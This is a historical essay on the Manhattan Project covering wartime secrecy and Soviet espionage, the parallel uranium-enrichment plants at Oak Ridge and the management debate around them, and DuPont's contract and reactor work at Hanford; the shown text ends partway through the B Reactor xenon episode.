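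Feynman was a practiced storyteller recalling events from thirty years earlier, so the dialogue may not be exact. But the danger was real. In June 1958, enriched uranium solution collected in a drum at Y-12, the same electromagnetic site, and started a chain reaction that irradiated eight workers, all of whom survived the immediate effects.

Groves described his rule as letting each man know everything he needed for his job. By that standard, the Oak Ridge engineers should have had the information from the start, but the rule only worked if someone knew what they needed. The people who understood slow neutrons had little idea how the plant stored its uranium, and the people storing it had no reason to ask about neutrons. Segrè discovered the problem only because he happened to be allowed into both places and looked at the containers.

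### The press and Germany

When Bush and his colleagues handed the work to the Army in 1942, they expected tighter security. They wanted to keep the Axis powers from learning about the bomb, avoid provoking Germany into speeding up its own work, and preserve the surprise if the United States used the bomb.

American newspapers were the obvious risk, and the government had no general power to censor them. The Office of Censorship relied on a voluntary code. In February 1943, Bush proposed extending it to atomic energy. Groves at first feared that a warning would do more harm than good, because it would tell every editor in the country what the secret was about. On 28 June 1943, the Office nevertheless asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atom smashing, atomic energy or any of a list of elements. The list included ytterbium and hafnium as well as uranium, presumably to disguise the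 interest in uranium. The district's staff, including several members of the Women's Army Corps, checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for slips.

The censors let local papers near Oak Ridge and Hanford print some stories, because total silence about thousands of new workers and court cases over land would have attracted more attention. But in late 1943 a Washington Post columnist reported that Truman's committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington state. Around the same time, several Tennessee papers quoted the head of the state's draft system on secret production of a weapon that might end the war. The Office of Censorship had the stories withdrawn before they spread far. Editors kept the secret well considering how many people worked at the sites, and their cooperation was largely voluntary.

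The policy also appears to have worked against Germany, although it is hard to say how much it mattered. Early in 1944 the Military Policy Committee reported that it had found no Axis espionage against the project, only "suspicious indications". Investigators never definitely traced any sabotage to enemy agents either. But as Gosling notes, German scientists were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. A leak might have alarmed the German government into trying harder, but Germany would still have had to find the factories, materials and years that the Americans needed.

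### The Soviet Union

The spies who got into the project worked for the Soviet Union, a wartime ally. In early 1943 the FBI and Army counterintelligence learned that Communist employees of the Berkeley laboratory were passing information to party members, who gave it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the employees, and the Army drafted some of them into harmless postings where it could watch them. By April 1944 a Soviet agent trained as an engineer had obtained considerable technical information from the Chicago laboratory. One of the employees dismissed from that laboratory, a reserve officer, took highly classified papers with him, and security officers later found them in his baggage in northern Canada.

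Officials thought the system was working because they had caught these people. According to the project's internal history, in a passage Aftergood dates to 1944, prompt action had prevented the loss of any substantial amount of information. But counterintelligence agents did not learn about the most useful spying, at Los Alamos, until after the war.

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who came with the British team, gave away the most. He began passing secrets in Britain in 1941, and while working in New York in 1944 he reported on gaseous diffusion. He worked on the theory of implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium core by compressing it with explosives, and in June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the bomb that the Army would test in July. The National Counterintelligence Center mistakenly dates his first disclosure to June 1945.

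Theodore Hall, a physicist recruited from Harvard, was about nineteen when he approached Soviet representatives in New York in October 1944. He too told them about implosion, so the Soviets could check two independent accounts against each other. American codebreakers later identified him from Soviet cables, but the government never charged him, and most Americans first heard of him in the 1990s. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant and machinist, worked on molds for the shaped explosives around the core. He supplied rough sketches through his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg's spy network, but they were less valuable than what the physicists gave. Greenglass's testimony became central to the trial that led to the execution of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg.

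Stricter compartments at Los Alamos would probably not have stopped the spying. Fuchs was calculating how implosion worked, Hall was running experiments on it and Greenglass was making parts for it. Each could have passed on his most useful information while knowing only what his job required. The larger failure was in deciding whom to trust, and the Americans had relied on the British to vet Fuchs.

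The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a near copy of the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history of the Soviet project, David Holloway judges that espionage saved one or two years. It could not have saved much more, because the Soviet project also had to find uranium and build reactors and chemical plants, which a drawing of a bomb did not supply. Soviet teams seized more than a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, reportedly thought that this alone had saved about a year. Bush and Conant had warned Stimson in September 1944 that any country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. The Soviet test came four years after the bombing of Nagasaki, so the spies may have done little more than keep the project to the schedule Bush and Conant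 expected.

Holloway also describes how secrecy helped reveal the project. In 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

### Did secrecy make the project faster?

There is a reasonable case that the project needed secrecy. Secrecy spared Groves from defending unproven factories at public hearings and explaining to 531 legislators why he was building several plants to do one job. In 1943 nobody could have promised Congress that any of them would work. Engel showed how much trouble one determined member could make, and he might have found many allies if the rumors of waste had reached the newspapers. The project also had to keep some facts from Germany, however inconvenient that was.

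But most of the speed seems to have come from the Army's wartime powers over money and contracts, which would have been just as useful if more members of Congress had known about the bomb. When Stimson and Bush briefed the congressional leaders, they met no resistance, and the three from the House said the weapon was well worth its high price. Their reaction suggests that officials overestimated the danger of telling people, though it does not prove that the whole Congress would have agreed, because these leaders were chosen for their discretion and the country was at war.

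Secrecy also slowed some of the work directly. The low priority rating that kept the project inconspicuous made equipment harder to order. Patterson complained that it was hard to recruit workers for plants whose purpose the Army would not explain. Negotiating the restrictions on scientists took time, as did working around them.

The argument for secrecy is strongest for the bomb's design and the amounts of material in it, and weakest for the accounts. Engel mostly wanted figures on land, housing and roads. When he first asked, the Army was still spending most of the money, and the War Department could have given him those figures without telling him anything about uranium.

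## Oak Ridge: several routes to enriched uranium at once

The Army built three plants at Oak Ridge to enrich uranium, each using a different method, because in 1942 nobody knew which method would work on the scale a bomb required. The two large plants, Y-12 and K-25, together cost $990 million, more than half of the project's total spending. Well into 1944, neither looked certain to succeed.

### Choosing without a front runner

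Expert opinion had already shifted several times by then. In 1940 many scientists favored the centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that pushes the heavier isotope outward, and it received much of the early money for enrichment. In July 1941 the British MAUD report dismissed both the centrifuge and electromagnetic separation and recommended gaseous diffusion. By March 1942 Bush was telling Roosevelt that Lawrence's electromagnetic work at Berkeley might offer a shortcut to the bomb.

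In May 1942 Bush told Conant to get recommendations from the scientists in charge of each approach, regardless of cost. According to Gosling, they met on 23 May to compare the centrifuge, gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and the plutonium reactor. They could not pick a front runner, so they recommended taking all four through pilot plants and into full production planning. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes a letter that Conant wrote to Bush that spring. Conant expected unforeseen delays to put some methods six months or a year behind others, and he warned that dropping some of them then might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

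By autumn the methods no longer looked equally promising. Severe vibration kept causing parts of Westinghouse's model centrifuge to fail, and a useful plant would have needed tens of thousands of the machines. The gaseous diffusion group at Columbia had not yet enriched any uranium. Lawrence had samples of enriched uranium, and the OSRD's S-1 Executive Committee considered backing only his method until Conant talked the members out of it.

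When Groves took over, he made it clear that he wanted a decision by the end of the year. On 12 November 1942 the Military Policy Committee, acting on his and Conant's advice, canceled the centrifuge. It decided to build the gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and plutonium reactor projects at full scale without pilot plants, the small working versions that engineers normally run to find faults before they build the factory. The S-1 Executive Committee agreed two days later, and Gosling reports that it ranked gaseous diffusion below the other two.

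That ranking lasted only a few weeks. On 18 November Groves asked Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a final review. Lewis's committee moved gaseous diffusion to first place and recommended only a small electromagnetic plant, because its members did not believe Lawrence could make enough uranium-235 to matter in the war. They had some reason to doubt it, since Berkeley's plans called for about 2,000 separation tanks to collect 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate per tank, a plant of 500 tanks would have needed more than five years to collect the uranium-235 used in the Hiroshima bomb, although in 1942 the scientists expected a bomb to need less.

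Conant reached the opposite conclusion because the two plants would start up differently. A gaseous diffusion plant is a chain of thousands of steps, each of which enriches the uranium very slightly, so it cannot produce highly enriched uranium until the whole chain is running. An electromagnetic tank produces some as soon as an operator gets it working. Conant thought Lawrence's method might supply a bomb in 1944 if everything went well. He and Lewis's committee compromised on 500 tanks. According to Y-12's local history, the method probably would not have survived the reviews without him.

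### Y-12: bending a beam

Lawrence called his separation tanks calutrons, after the University of California. Each one was a giant mass spectrometer. A source fired a beam of charged uranium atoms through a vacuum between the poles of a powerful magnet. The uranium-235 atoms curved more sharply than the others and landed in their own collector.

Stone and Webster designed and built the plant, and Tennessee Eastman, a chemical company, ran it. The engineers arranged 96 tanks and their magnets in an oval 122 feet long, which they called a racetrack. In January 1943 Groves told the contractors he wanted the first racetrack running by 1 July, although Lawrence's laboratory was still changing the design of the tanks. In March the designers added a second stage, in which smaller "Beta" racetracks would further enrich the uranium from the large "Alpha" racetracks.

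The magnets needed so much copper for their windings that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury and used it instead. Tennessee Eastman hired and trained nearly 5,000 people to operate and maintain the plant. Many of those at the controls were young women from local high schools, who each watched two panels.

In July 1943, before any of the Oak Ridge enrichment plants were running, Oppenheimer warned from Los Alamos that a bomb would need three times as much fissionable material as previously estimated. Groves responded by doubling the size of Y-12.

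When the first racetrack started up that autumn, tanks leaked and the magnets pulled them out of line. Welds broke, electrical circuits failed and operators made mistakes. The worst fault was in the magnet coils, which short-circuited because rust and sediment had got into their cooling oil. Groves came to Oak Ridge on 15 December and shut the racetrack down. The contractors sent the coils back to the manufacturer, Allis-Chalmers, for cleaning and took steps to prevent the fault from recurring. The second racetrack started up in January 1944 and did little better, but by the end of February it had made about 200 grams of uranium containing 12 percent uranium-235.

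The first four Alpha racetracks did not run together until April, four months late. The Beta stage opened in March with beams so poorly focused that Lawrence's team had to redesign it. Y-12 became more reliable gradually, not through any single repair, as Tennessee Eastman improved its maintenance and chemistry over the following year. By the winter of 1944–45, nine Alpha and three Beta racetracks were running fairly reliably, though still below their planned output.

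### K-25: thousands of small steps

Gaseous diffusion works because light molecules move faster than heavy ones at the same temperature. Engineers combine uranium with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas when warmed, and pump the gas against a barrier full of microscopic holes. The lighter, faster molecules hit the holes and pass through slightly more often.

A uranium hexafluoride molecule weighs 349 units if it contains uranium-235 and 352 if it contains uranium-238. Average speed varies with the inverse square root of weight, so the lighter molecules move faster by a factor of √(352/349), or about 1.0043. One pass through a perfect barrier therefore raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43 percent. To turn natural uranium into 90 percent uranium-235, a plant has to multiply that ratio by nearly 1,300, which would take almost 1,700 perfect steps.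 Real barriers are not perfect, and a marker text on Historical Marker Project gives a figure of about 3,000 steps for nearly pure uranium-235.

At every stage, pumps send the gas that does not get through the barrier back to an earlier stage, so most of it goes around many times. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Chapter X. The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion*, which reproduces part of the Smyth report, estimates that the first stage might have to handle 100,000 times the volume of gas that comes out at the top. This explains the size of K-25, a four-story, U-shaped building half a mile long. It also had what was then the world's largest steam-electric power plant.

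The engineering firm Kellogg set up a company called Kellex to design K-25, and Union Carbide operated the plant. The J. A. Jones Construction Company built housing for its workers at the site, which grew into a settlement of about 15,000 people that residents called Happy Valley. Supporters of K-25's method liked its simple theory and continuous operation. According to the Department of Energy, they also expected less mechanical trouble than with the other methods.

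Nearly all the difficulty was in the barrier. It needed millions of holes per square inch, all too small to see with an ordinary microscope, in a material that hexafluoride would not corrode. Nickel was the best candidate, but nobody could make a good enough nickel barrier when the Army began work on the main building, one of the largest in the world, in September 1943.

Nuclear Museum credits the eventual solution to Columbia's laboratory, Kellex and Union Carbide. In January 1944 Groves switched to a new barrier made from nickel powder, which Kellex had done much to develop, and had a factory in Decatur, Illinois, re-equipped to produce it. This was very risky because the factory had already installed machinery for the older design. By the summer even the British, who had championed gaseous diffusion from the start, had given up on it and were urging Groves to expand Y-12 instead. But adequate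 barriers did arrive, Union Carbide tested the system for leaks over the winter, and K-25 began enriching uranium early in 1945.

### S-50: the method everyone had turned down

The physicist Philip Abelson had been working on a fourth method, thermal diffusion, since 1940. He put liquid uranium hexafluoride into the narrow gap between two vertical pipes, one inside the other, then heated the inner pipe with steam and cooled the outer one with water. The lighter isotope, uranium-235, tended to collect near the hot wall, where the liquid rose, so the liquid at the top gradually became richer in it.

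The Uranium Committee looked at this method in 1940 and decided that it was not worth pursuing. Bush and Conant reached a similar conclusion in 1942 because they thought it would take too long. Abelson carried on at the Navy's research laboratory, and Roosevelt had ordered that the bomb should be an Army program without the Navy. As a result, Groves knew little about the work until Oppenheimer wrote to him about it in the spring of 1944. (Gosling dates the letter to late April, while Lenfle puts the suggestion in June.)

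Oppenheimer proposed using thermal diffusion to enrich uranium only slightly, then sending the product to Y-12 for further enrichment. Abelson was already building a plant of 100 columns at the Philadelphia Navy Yard. Groves hired the H. K. Ferguson Company of Cleveland to build 21 copies of it at Oak Ridge in ninety days. The new plant, called S-50, would have 2,142 columns in all. The schedule was conceivable only because K-25's power plant was almost finished and K-25 did not need all the power yet, so the boilers could supply steam to S-50.

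A Ferguson subsidiary ran the S-50 plant, which cost far less than Y-12 or K-25. Oak Ridge's spending outside those two plants came to $198 million, which covered S-50, the pilot plutonium reactor, and the site's general services. The Army had no use for S-50 after the war. According to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building*, it was much less efficient than K-25 and was torn down soon afterwards.

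### Rivals in a chain

Groves's deputy Nichols was responsible for coordinating the three plants. At first S-50 sent its slightly enriched uranium to Y-12. In February 1945 the committee planning production worked out that uranium should go through S-50, then K-25, then Y-12, and K-25's performance in April confirmed this.

The table below shows why the order made sense. The shares of uranium-235 for natural uranium and for the bomb are historical, but those for S-50 and K-25 are rounded assumptions to illustrate the arithmetic. K-25's real output changed during 1945 as its operators brought more of the plant into use. The last column gives the amount of uranium needed to supply the 0.8 kilograms of uranium-235 in one kilogram of bomb material, assuming no losses.

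| Point in the chain | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium containing 0.8 kg of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.7% | 114 kg |
| After S-50 | 0.9% | 89 kg |
| After K-25 | 7% | 11 kg |
| After Y-12 | 80% | 1 kg |

On these figures, Y-12 has to process only a tenth as much uranium as it would starting from natural uranium. Even S-50's small enrichment, from 0.7 to 0.9 percent, helps, because each kilogram going into the next plant then contains over a quarter more uranium-235.

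The general reason, Smyth wrote in 1945, is that the best process for an early stage of separation may not be the best for a later one. At the start, a plant has to remove a huge amount of uranium-238, and diffusion suits that because pumps can move gas through it continuously. Calutrons could process only a little uranium at a time but enriched it far more in each pass. When an Alpha racetrack took natural uranium to 12 percent, it did the work of nearly 700 perfect diffusion steps in a single pass. Calutrons were therefore a good choice for finishing a small quantity of uranium that another plant had already enriched.

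The best method also depended on when the government needed the uranium. Y-12 did the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb, and K-25 was ready barely in time to help. But the Department of Energy writes that K-25 produced far more in the fall of 1945 than its designers had predicted, and its process, gaseous diffusion, became the only one the United States used to enrich uranium during the Cold War. If a committee had chosen only the best long-term method in 1942, it might have picked gaseous diffusion and had no uranium bomb by August 1945.

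### The arithmetic of parallel approaches

Researchers use the term "parallel approaches" for the strategy of funding several ways of reaching one goal at the same time because nobody can tell in advance which will succeed. Suppose there are three routes, each with a 40 percent chance of working, and that whether one works doesn't affect the others' chances. The probability that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, so the chance that at least one works is about 78 percent, almost double the chance of any single route.

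Each extra route helps less than the one before it. In the same example, a second route adds 24 percentage points, a third adds 14 and a fourth adds 9. According to Lenfle, economists at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, also found in the 1950s that the benefit fell quickly beyond three or four attempts. One of them, Richard Nelson, used the atomic bomb as his example in 1959. He thought parallel work made most sense when time was too short to try one approach after another.

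The real routes were not independent, because some problems could hurt all of them at once. When Oppenheimer tripled the estimate of the material a bomb required, every plant looked too small. The plants also competed for skilled workers and sometimes relied on the same suppliers. Allis-Chalmers, which had to clean Y-12's magnet coils, was also late with blowers for Oak Ridge. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a common problem that stops all three routes, and that each route otherwise has a 50 percent chance of working. Each route then has a 40 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 70 percent, compared with 78 percent if the routes were independent.

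The plants also affected each other directly. S-50 could not run without K-25's boilers. Because K-25's barrier was delayed, Y-12 would receive uranium that was much less enriched than its designers had expected, and they had to alter the Alpha racetracks to process it.

But the hypothetical also leaves out the main thing that went right. The project got its uranium because three disappointing plants could each do part of the enrichment. The hypothetical treats every route as either a success or a failure, and by that standard an observer in the summer of 1944 would have judged all the uranium routes failures. Y-12 was producing too little, K-25 had no proven barrier, and the experts had rejected thermal diffusion more than once.

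### Lenfle's reading

Lenfle argues that most writers on parallel approaches, including Nelson, overlook the possibility of combining them. They describe managers who start several projects, wait until they know more, and keep the winner. In Lenfle's account, the Manhattan Project worked that way until mid-1944. Then that summer's crisis forced its leaders to add thermal diffusion, combine the enrichment plants, and switch most of Los Alamos's people from one bomb design to another. He concludes that parallel work is valuable partly because it gives managers more to recombine when their plans fail.

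He also gives two reasons why the plants could be combined. They all made the same product, uranium enriched in uranium-235, so one plant's output could become another's input. A uranium plant and a plutonium reactor could not be combined this way. Groves and Oppenheimer also knew enough about the whole project to see the connection and had the authority to act on it. Very few other people could have done so, because Groves divided up information so strictly.

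Lenfle's account usefully corrects the simple story of a race, but its chronology is too tidy. Y-12 already had two stages in series by March 1943. Gosling recounts that in late summer 1943, Groves's planners dropped the most troublesome upper part of K-25 and decided that the plant would enrich uranium to about 50 percent and pass it to Y-12. So planners stopped treating the two big plants purely as rivals almost a year before the crisis in which Lenfle says they were combined. The new ideas in 1944 were to add S-50 and to accept much less enriched uranium from K-25 than anyone had wanted.

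Lenfle also makes the connection sound easier than it was when he writes that the processes could be combined "without modifying production". According to Gosling, engineers had to extensively redesign and retool tanks, doors and liners to use K-25's weaker product in the Alpha racetracks. The link was possible because the plants made the same product, but it still took months of work before Y-12 could use K-25's output.

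Lenfle thinks that feeding Y-12 with uranium from the other plants "very probably saved the uranium path to the bomb". That seems a little strong, since Y-12 was making some highly enriched uranium anyway and would presumably have accumulated enough for a bomb eventually. But the stock reached one bomb's worth only in mid-July 1945, so even a modest loss of production would have delayed the attack on Hiroshima.

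### Did the project break the rules of management?

Modern project managers usually learn a phased approach, in which they define the goal and the design at the beginning, divide the work into stages, and formally review each stage before paying for the next. In *Lost Roots*, Lenfle and Loch point out that the leaders of the projects that supposedly founded the discipline, in the 1940s and 1950s, instead set goals that nobody yet knew how to reach, ran several attempts in parallel, and changed those attempts as they learned. Lenfle and Loch blame the shift on Robert McNamara's Defense Department, which imposed tighter control on its programs in the 1960s, and on the professional bodies that turned its practices into general standards.

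This description of Oak Ridge is mostly right. Groves started building K-25 before it had a barrier and Y-12 before its tank design was settled. He said in October 1942 that if one method was good and another promising, the project should build both, because time mattered more than money.

The project did have reviews that could stop work, though. Roosevelt had limited Bush to research and development pending his further approval, and the centrifuge failed the November 1942 review, much as a weak proposal would under the phased approach. The project followed something like normal stages while the work was cheap, then abandoned them when construction began.

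Groves kept several methods going into the most expensive part of the work, where each additional method cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Nelson recommended nearly the opposite, which was to run several preliminary studies, because they cost relatively little, and shorten the list as estimates improved. Groves's decision makes sense only if a delay of a few months would be extremely harmful, as it seemed to be while Germany might be building a bomb too.

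Skipping the pilot plants is easier to defend. A pilot version of Y-12 might well have revealed the dirty cooling oil, but designing, building and testing one would probably have taken longer than the four-month delay to the first four Alpha racetracks. K-25 was a worse gamble, because without a working barrier the Army would have had a half-mile-long building it could not use.

One success also cannot show how often the strategy works, and projects that bet on several unproven technologies and fail tend not to become case studies. Lenfle denies that the wartime setting limits his findings. He accepts that Roosevelt's support gave Groves almost unlimited resources, but argues that this simply gave the managers more freedom to try things. That support also hid the cost of their mistakes, which most managers would have to justify.

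Lenfle and Loch (2017) are more cautious in *Has Megaproject management lost its way*. They concede that the same methods might not repeat some of the old successes, because large national-priority projects had fewer competing interests to satisfy then. They still think managers of uncertain projects could use some of the techniques. *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management*, an Acquisition Talk blog post on defense buying, applies their earlier argument to overlapping Pentagon programs in artificial intelligence and hypersonic weapons, and defends the overlap as a way to discover what works. That is a good argument for funding several small experiments. To justify several full-scale plants, as at Oak Ridge, the Pentagon would also need a deadline that made waiting for the results worse than building the wrong thing.

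## Hanford: DuPont as industrial partner

For each of the two big enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Groves used one company to build the plant and another to run it. For plutonium, he wanted a single company to design, build and operate both the reactors, then called piles, and the chemical plants that would extract plutonium from the used fuel. He wanted DuPont, which was reluctant to take the job.

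### Why Groves wanted one firm

The Army first gave the plutonium work to Stone and Webster, the project's main contractor. By October 1942, according to Smyth, the project's parts had become too scattered and complicated for one company to handle at the necessary speed, so Groves looked for another firm to take over plutonium.

DuPont had made explosives since 1802 and later expanded into chemicals such as nylon. It had long designed and built the factories it ran, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*. During the First World War it built the Old Hickory plant near Nashville, which could make 900,000 pounds of smokeless powder a day, and built a town for 30,000 workers. A plutonium plant in a remote area would also need a town. Hiring one firm spared Groves much of the trouble of coordinating several, and the engineers who designed the reactors worked for the company that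 would have to run them.

Some of the Chicago scientists thought they could manage without a big company. In a passage of his memoir quoted on the blog Isegoria, Groves recalls that several of them told him that October they would design and build the plant themselves if he gave them fifty to one hundred junior engineers and draftsmen. He thought this absurd, since construction needed 45,000 workers at its peak. The comparison is a little unfair because most of the workers were not designing anything, but the scientists had offered to do the construction too.

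### Why DuPont hesitated

DuPont learned about the project in stages. It lent chemical engineers to Chicago in August and September 1942 without knowing what they were working on. On 3 October it agreed to help design a small plant for separating plutonium, still without knowing the purpose. On 31 October Groves asked it to take on the full-scale works and told company officials that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer.

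DuPont sent a team to Chicago to study the research. On 10 November its executives told Groves and Compton that regular production might be possible in 1945 if every assumption turned out favorably, but that the odds were poor. The company was also short of technical staff, and its executives remembered the years after the First World War, when critics had called DuPont a "merchant of death" for its profits on munitions.

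The fullest statement of the company's doubts is *1943 Memorandum Construction*, a description of the Hanford project that the government, the University of Chicago and DuPont agreed on in September 1943. It records that DuPont knew chemistry but had no experience of nuclear physics and that, as far as those involved knew, no other industrial firm in the country had any either. Before committing itself, DuPont had asked the government to compare plutonium with the other routes to a bomb. The government then borrowed three DuPont employees for the five-member review committee under Warren Lewis. Gosling describes their appointment as one of Groves's ways of drawing the company in, though it may also have been a response to DuPont's request.

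DuPont had good reason to record its reluctance, since it wanted protection from lawsuits and renewed accusations of profiteering. But the other two parties also accepted this account, and the company's behavior after the war fits it. According to the Nuclear Museum, Crawford Greenewalt, the DuPont engineer who became its link with Chicago, said that once the President had given his assurance, accepting was "a question of patriotic duty". Groves issued a letter of intent on 1 December 1942, the day before Fermi's first chain reaction, and DuPont signed on 21 December.

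### The contract

DuPont signed a letter contract, a preliminary agreement that let work start before the two sides settled a formal contract. The formal contract was still unsigned nine months later. The main terms were as follows.

| Term | What the two sides agreed |
|---|---|
| Costs | The government paid all of them, including a share of DuPont's general overheads |
| Fee | One dollar |
| Liability | The government covered DuPont against losses and claims arising from the work |
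| Performance | DuPont would try to build and run the plant, but guaranteed no output, date or cost |
| Patents | The government received all rights |
| Staff | DuPont kept its people on its own payroll and pay scales |
| Withdrawal | DuPont could leave after the war |

Wartime contracts usually paid a firm its costs plus a fixed fee, so that it could not earn more by spending more. DuPont refused any profit, and according to Groves, the contract included a one-dollar fee only for legal reasons. In another extract from his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*, he claims that the government paid the dollar soon after Japan's surrender, and that auditors then asked for 33 cents back because the contract had not run its full term. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reports instead that DuPont had to wait several years for its dollar.

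The liability clause mattered far more than the fee. River water would cool the planned reactors and also absorb some of the neutrons. If the flow stopped for a few seconds and the control rods also failed, water in the middle of the reactor would start to boil within three seconds. Steam would then push out the remaining water, and with less water to absorb neutrons, the reaction would speed up just as the cooling failed. According to the 1943 memorandum, this could burst the reactor and spread a cloud of radioactive uranium smoke that would kill or injure people until the air had diluted it. Tests suggested that rising temperature would slow the reaction before the uranium melted, but had not settled the question.

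DuPont probably could not have found insurance against such an accident in 1943, because no insurer could be told what the factory was for. The government therefore accepted responsibility for the results of the work, including DuPont's errors of judgment and its employees' mistakes. Such broad cover was apparently not unusual then. Route Fifty's *Federal Contract Law* (2003) describes a similar clause in DuPont's 1940 contract for an ordnance plant in West Virginia. The company and the government were still in court over it in 2002.

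The terms on staff mattered because DuPont salaries were one and a half to two and a half times what the government or a university paid for similar work. Few of the company's best engineers would have given up that pay and their seniority to become temporary civil servants.

The government thus carried nearly all the financial risk. If the reactors failed, taxpayers would lose several hundred million dollars, while DuPont would lose one dollar. The government would also have to store the waste indefinitely, and the parties expected 25 million gallons of it for each year of full operation. DuPont risked its reputation and the health of its employees, and it committed some of its best engineers to the project when it had plenty of other war work.

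The withdrawal clause also meant that the government could lose its operator. In September 1945, DuPont asked Groves to find a replacement. Patterson, by then Secretary of War, could not persuade Walter Carpenter, the company's president, to keep DuPont at Hanford beyond October 1946, and General Electric took over. Carpenter remarked in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Walter S. Carpenter's Interview* that DuPont did not gain much by getting out, because the government soon came back with a bigger job. In 1950 it asked the company to build new reactors in South Carolina. DuPont's fee was again one dollar, and Greenewalt, who had succeeded Carpenter, wanted full responsibility for the plant and a letter from Truman confirming that national security required it.

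### Who controlled the reactor design

The physicists in Chicago had invented the process and expected to direct its development. Eugene Wigner's group there was already designing a water-cooled production reactor. Greenewalt thought the laboratory should shrink and act as a consultant. The Department of Energy writes that DuPont insisted on complete control from the start, and that Groves and Compton welcomed this.

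DuPont and the University of Chicago agreed to divide the work. Under the rule quoted in Nuclear News (2018), DuPont would design the pilot plant at Oak Ridge, a small reactor and separation plant, while Chicago would "check the design" and be responsible for the physics and chemistry. At Hanford, the university had to agree to every major technical decision before DuPont acted on it.

DuPont wanted the physicists' approval, although this seems to give them a veto over a company that had demanded complete control. It was unwilling to take responsibility for physics it did not understand. The university checked DuPont's decisions against what it knew. Neither guaranteed success, and the government accepted the consequences if both were wrong.

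The choice of coolant shows how this worked. DuPont's engineers assessed four reactor designs in late 1942 and, according to Gosling, preferred helium cooling and ranked water cooling last. Water absorbs neutrons, and a reaction dies out if k, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before, stays below 1. Fermi's experiments gave a higher k than anyone had expected, so a reactor could lose some neutrons to water and keep running. Helium would also have to circulate under pressure through equipment that was hard to design and obtain. DuPont switched to water cooling, which Wigner's group had been working on all along.

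DuPont's industrial experience mattered more in choosing the separation process. The used fuel would contain too little plutonium to form a visible solid when chemists tried to separate it from the solution, so they had to add another chemical that would form a solid and carry the plutonium down with it. The two leading candidates were lanthanum fluoride and bismuth phosphate, and Seaborg, who had led the research, saw little reason to prefer either. Greenewalt picked bismuth phosphate, partly because lanthanum fluoride was corrosive and the plant would be so radioactive that workers might never be able to repair it.

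The chemists got on well with DuPont throughout, while the physicists, in Gosling's phrase, "chafed under DuPont domination". The Department of Energy's historians think relations improved as the two sides came to respect each other. Some resentment lasted on both sides, though. Bankoff, who had worked on the first Hanford reactor, complained in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (2004) that histories of the project still largely left out DuPont's engineers.

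### Building the plant

Because of the danger of an accident, the planners wanted a site with no town of more than 1,000 people within twenty miles of the operating area, and no main railroad or highway within ten miles of a reactor or separation plant. They also needed a large, cold river and plenty of electricity, so the site could not be completely isolated. Two DuPont engineers and an Army officer spent Christmas week of 1942 looking at five places in the West and chose Hanford, on the Columbia River in Washington state. The government bought about 220 square miles and leased another 400 around the operating area to keep people out.

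- 2 January 1943: the DuPont engineers recommend Hanford.
- 9 February 1943: the Army begins formal acquisition of the land.
- Mid-1943: construction begins.
- November 1943: the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge begins operating.
- 26 September 1944: the first Hanford reactor, called B, starts up.
- 25 December 1944: operators remove the first irradiated fuel from B.
- Early February 1945: Los Alamos receives its first Hanford plutonium.

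The whole sequence took twenty-five months. DuPont and the Army built a temporary camp for up to 51,000 people, and permanent housing for up to 17,500 at nearby Richland. The Department of Energy calls Hanford the largest single construction project of the war. According to the department's *100 Area*, crews did other work first because they could not start on the reactors until DuPont released the basic drawings.

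Each reactor was a block of graphite about the size of a house, crossed by horizontal aluminum tubes. The tubes held uranium cylinders called slugs, and cooling water flowed around them through a gap less than a tenth of an inch wide. DuPont would normally have built a plant like this in stages, learning from each before starting the next. This time it designed the pilot plant and the full-scale plant simultaneously. The pilot reactor would be air-cooled and have only 0.4 percent of the power of a Hanford reactor. When the three parties agreed on their memorandum in September 1943, chemists had made about four-millionths of a pound of plutonium in all, and DuPont was building a plant to produce about a pound a day.

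Even the amount of plutonium required was a guess. The government told DuPont it would need lots of 15 to 18 kilograms. DuPont drew up a tentative schedule showing how soon one, two, three or four reactors could produce lots of that size, and the government's contracting officer then ordered three reactors instead of the planned four. A single lot turned out to be more than enough for two bomb cores.

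The operators also saved time on storage. The plan was to keep used fuel under water for two months, so that it became less radioactive before chemists dissolved it. But Los Alamos had plutonium about six weeks after the first fuel left the reactor, so storage must have been shorter.

### Xenon

B Reactor ran well at first, but then its power began to fall. The operators pulled out control rods, which absorb neutrons, to keep it going, but by the next day it had shut itself down. The physicist Leona Woods Marshall remembered it as "just plain dead" (*How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*, Los Alamos Daily Post). Later it restarted without any repair, then lost power again.

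John Wheeler, a physicist who had worked at the Chicago laboratory before joining DuPont's effort, worked out the cause from the timing. In an interview on Web of Stories, he recalls reasoning that a harmless substance was building up in the fuel and then decaying into one that absorbed neutrons. He estimated from the delays roughly how long each substance lasted, then found a pair with matching times on a wall chart of atomic nuclei.

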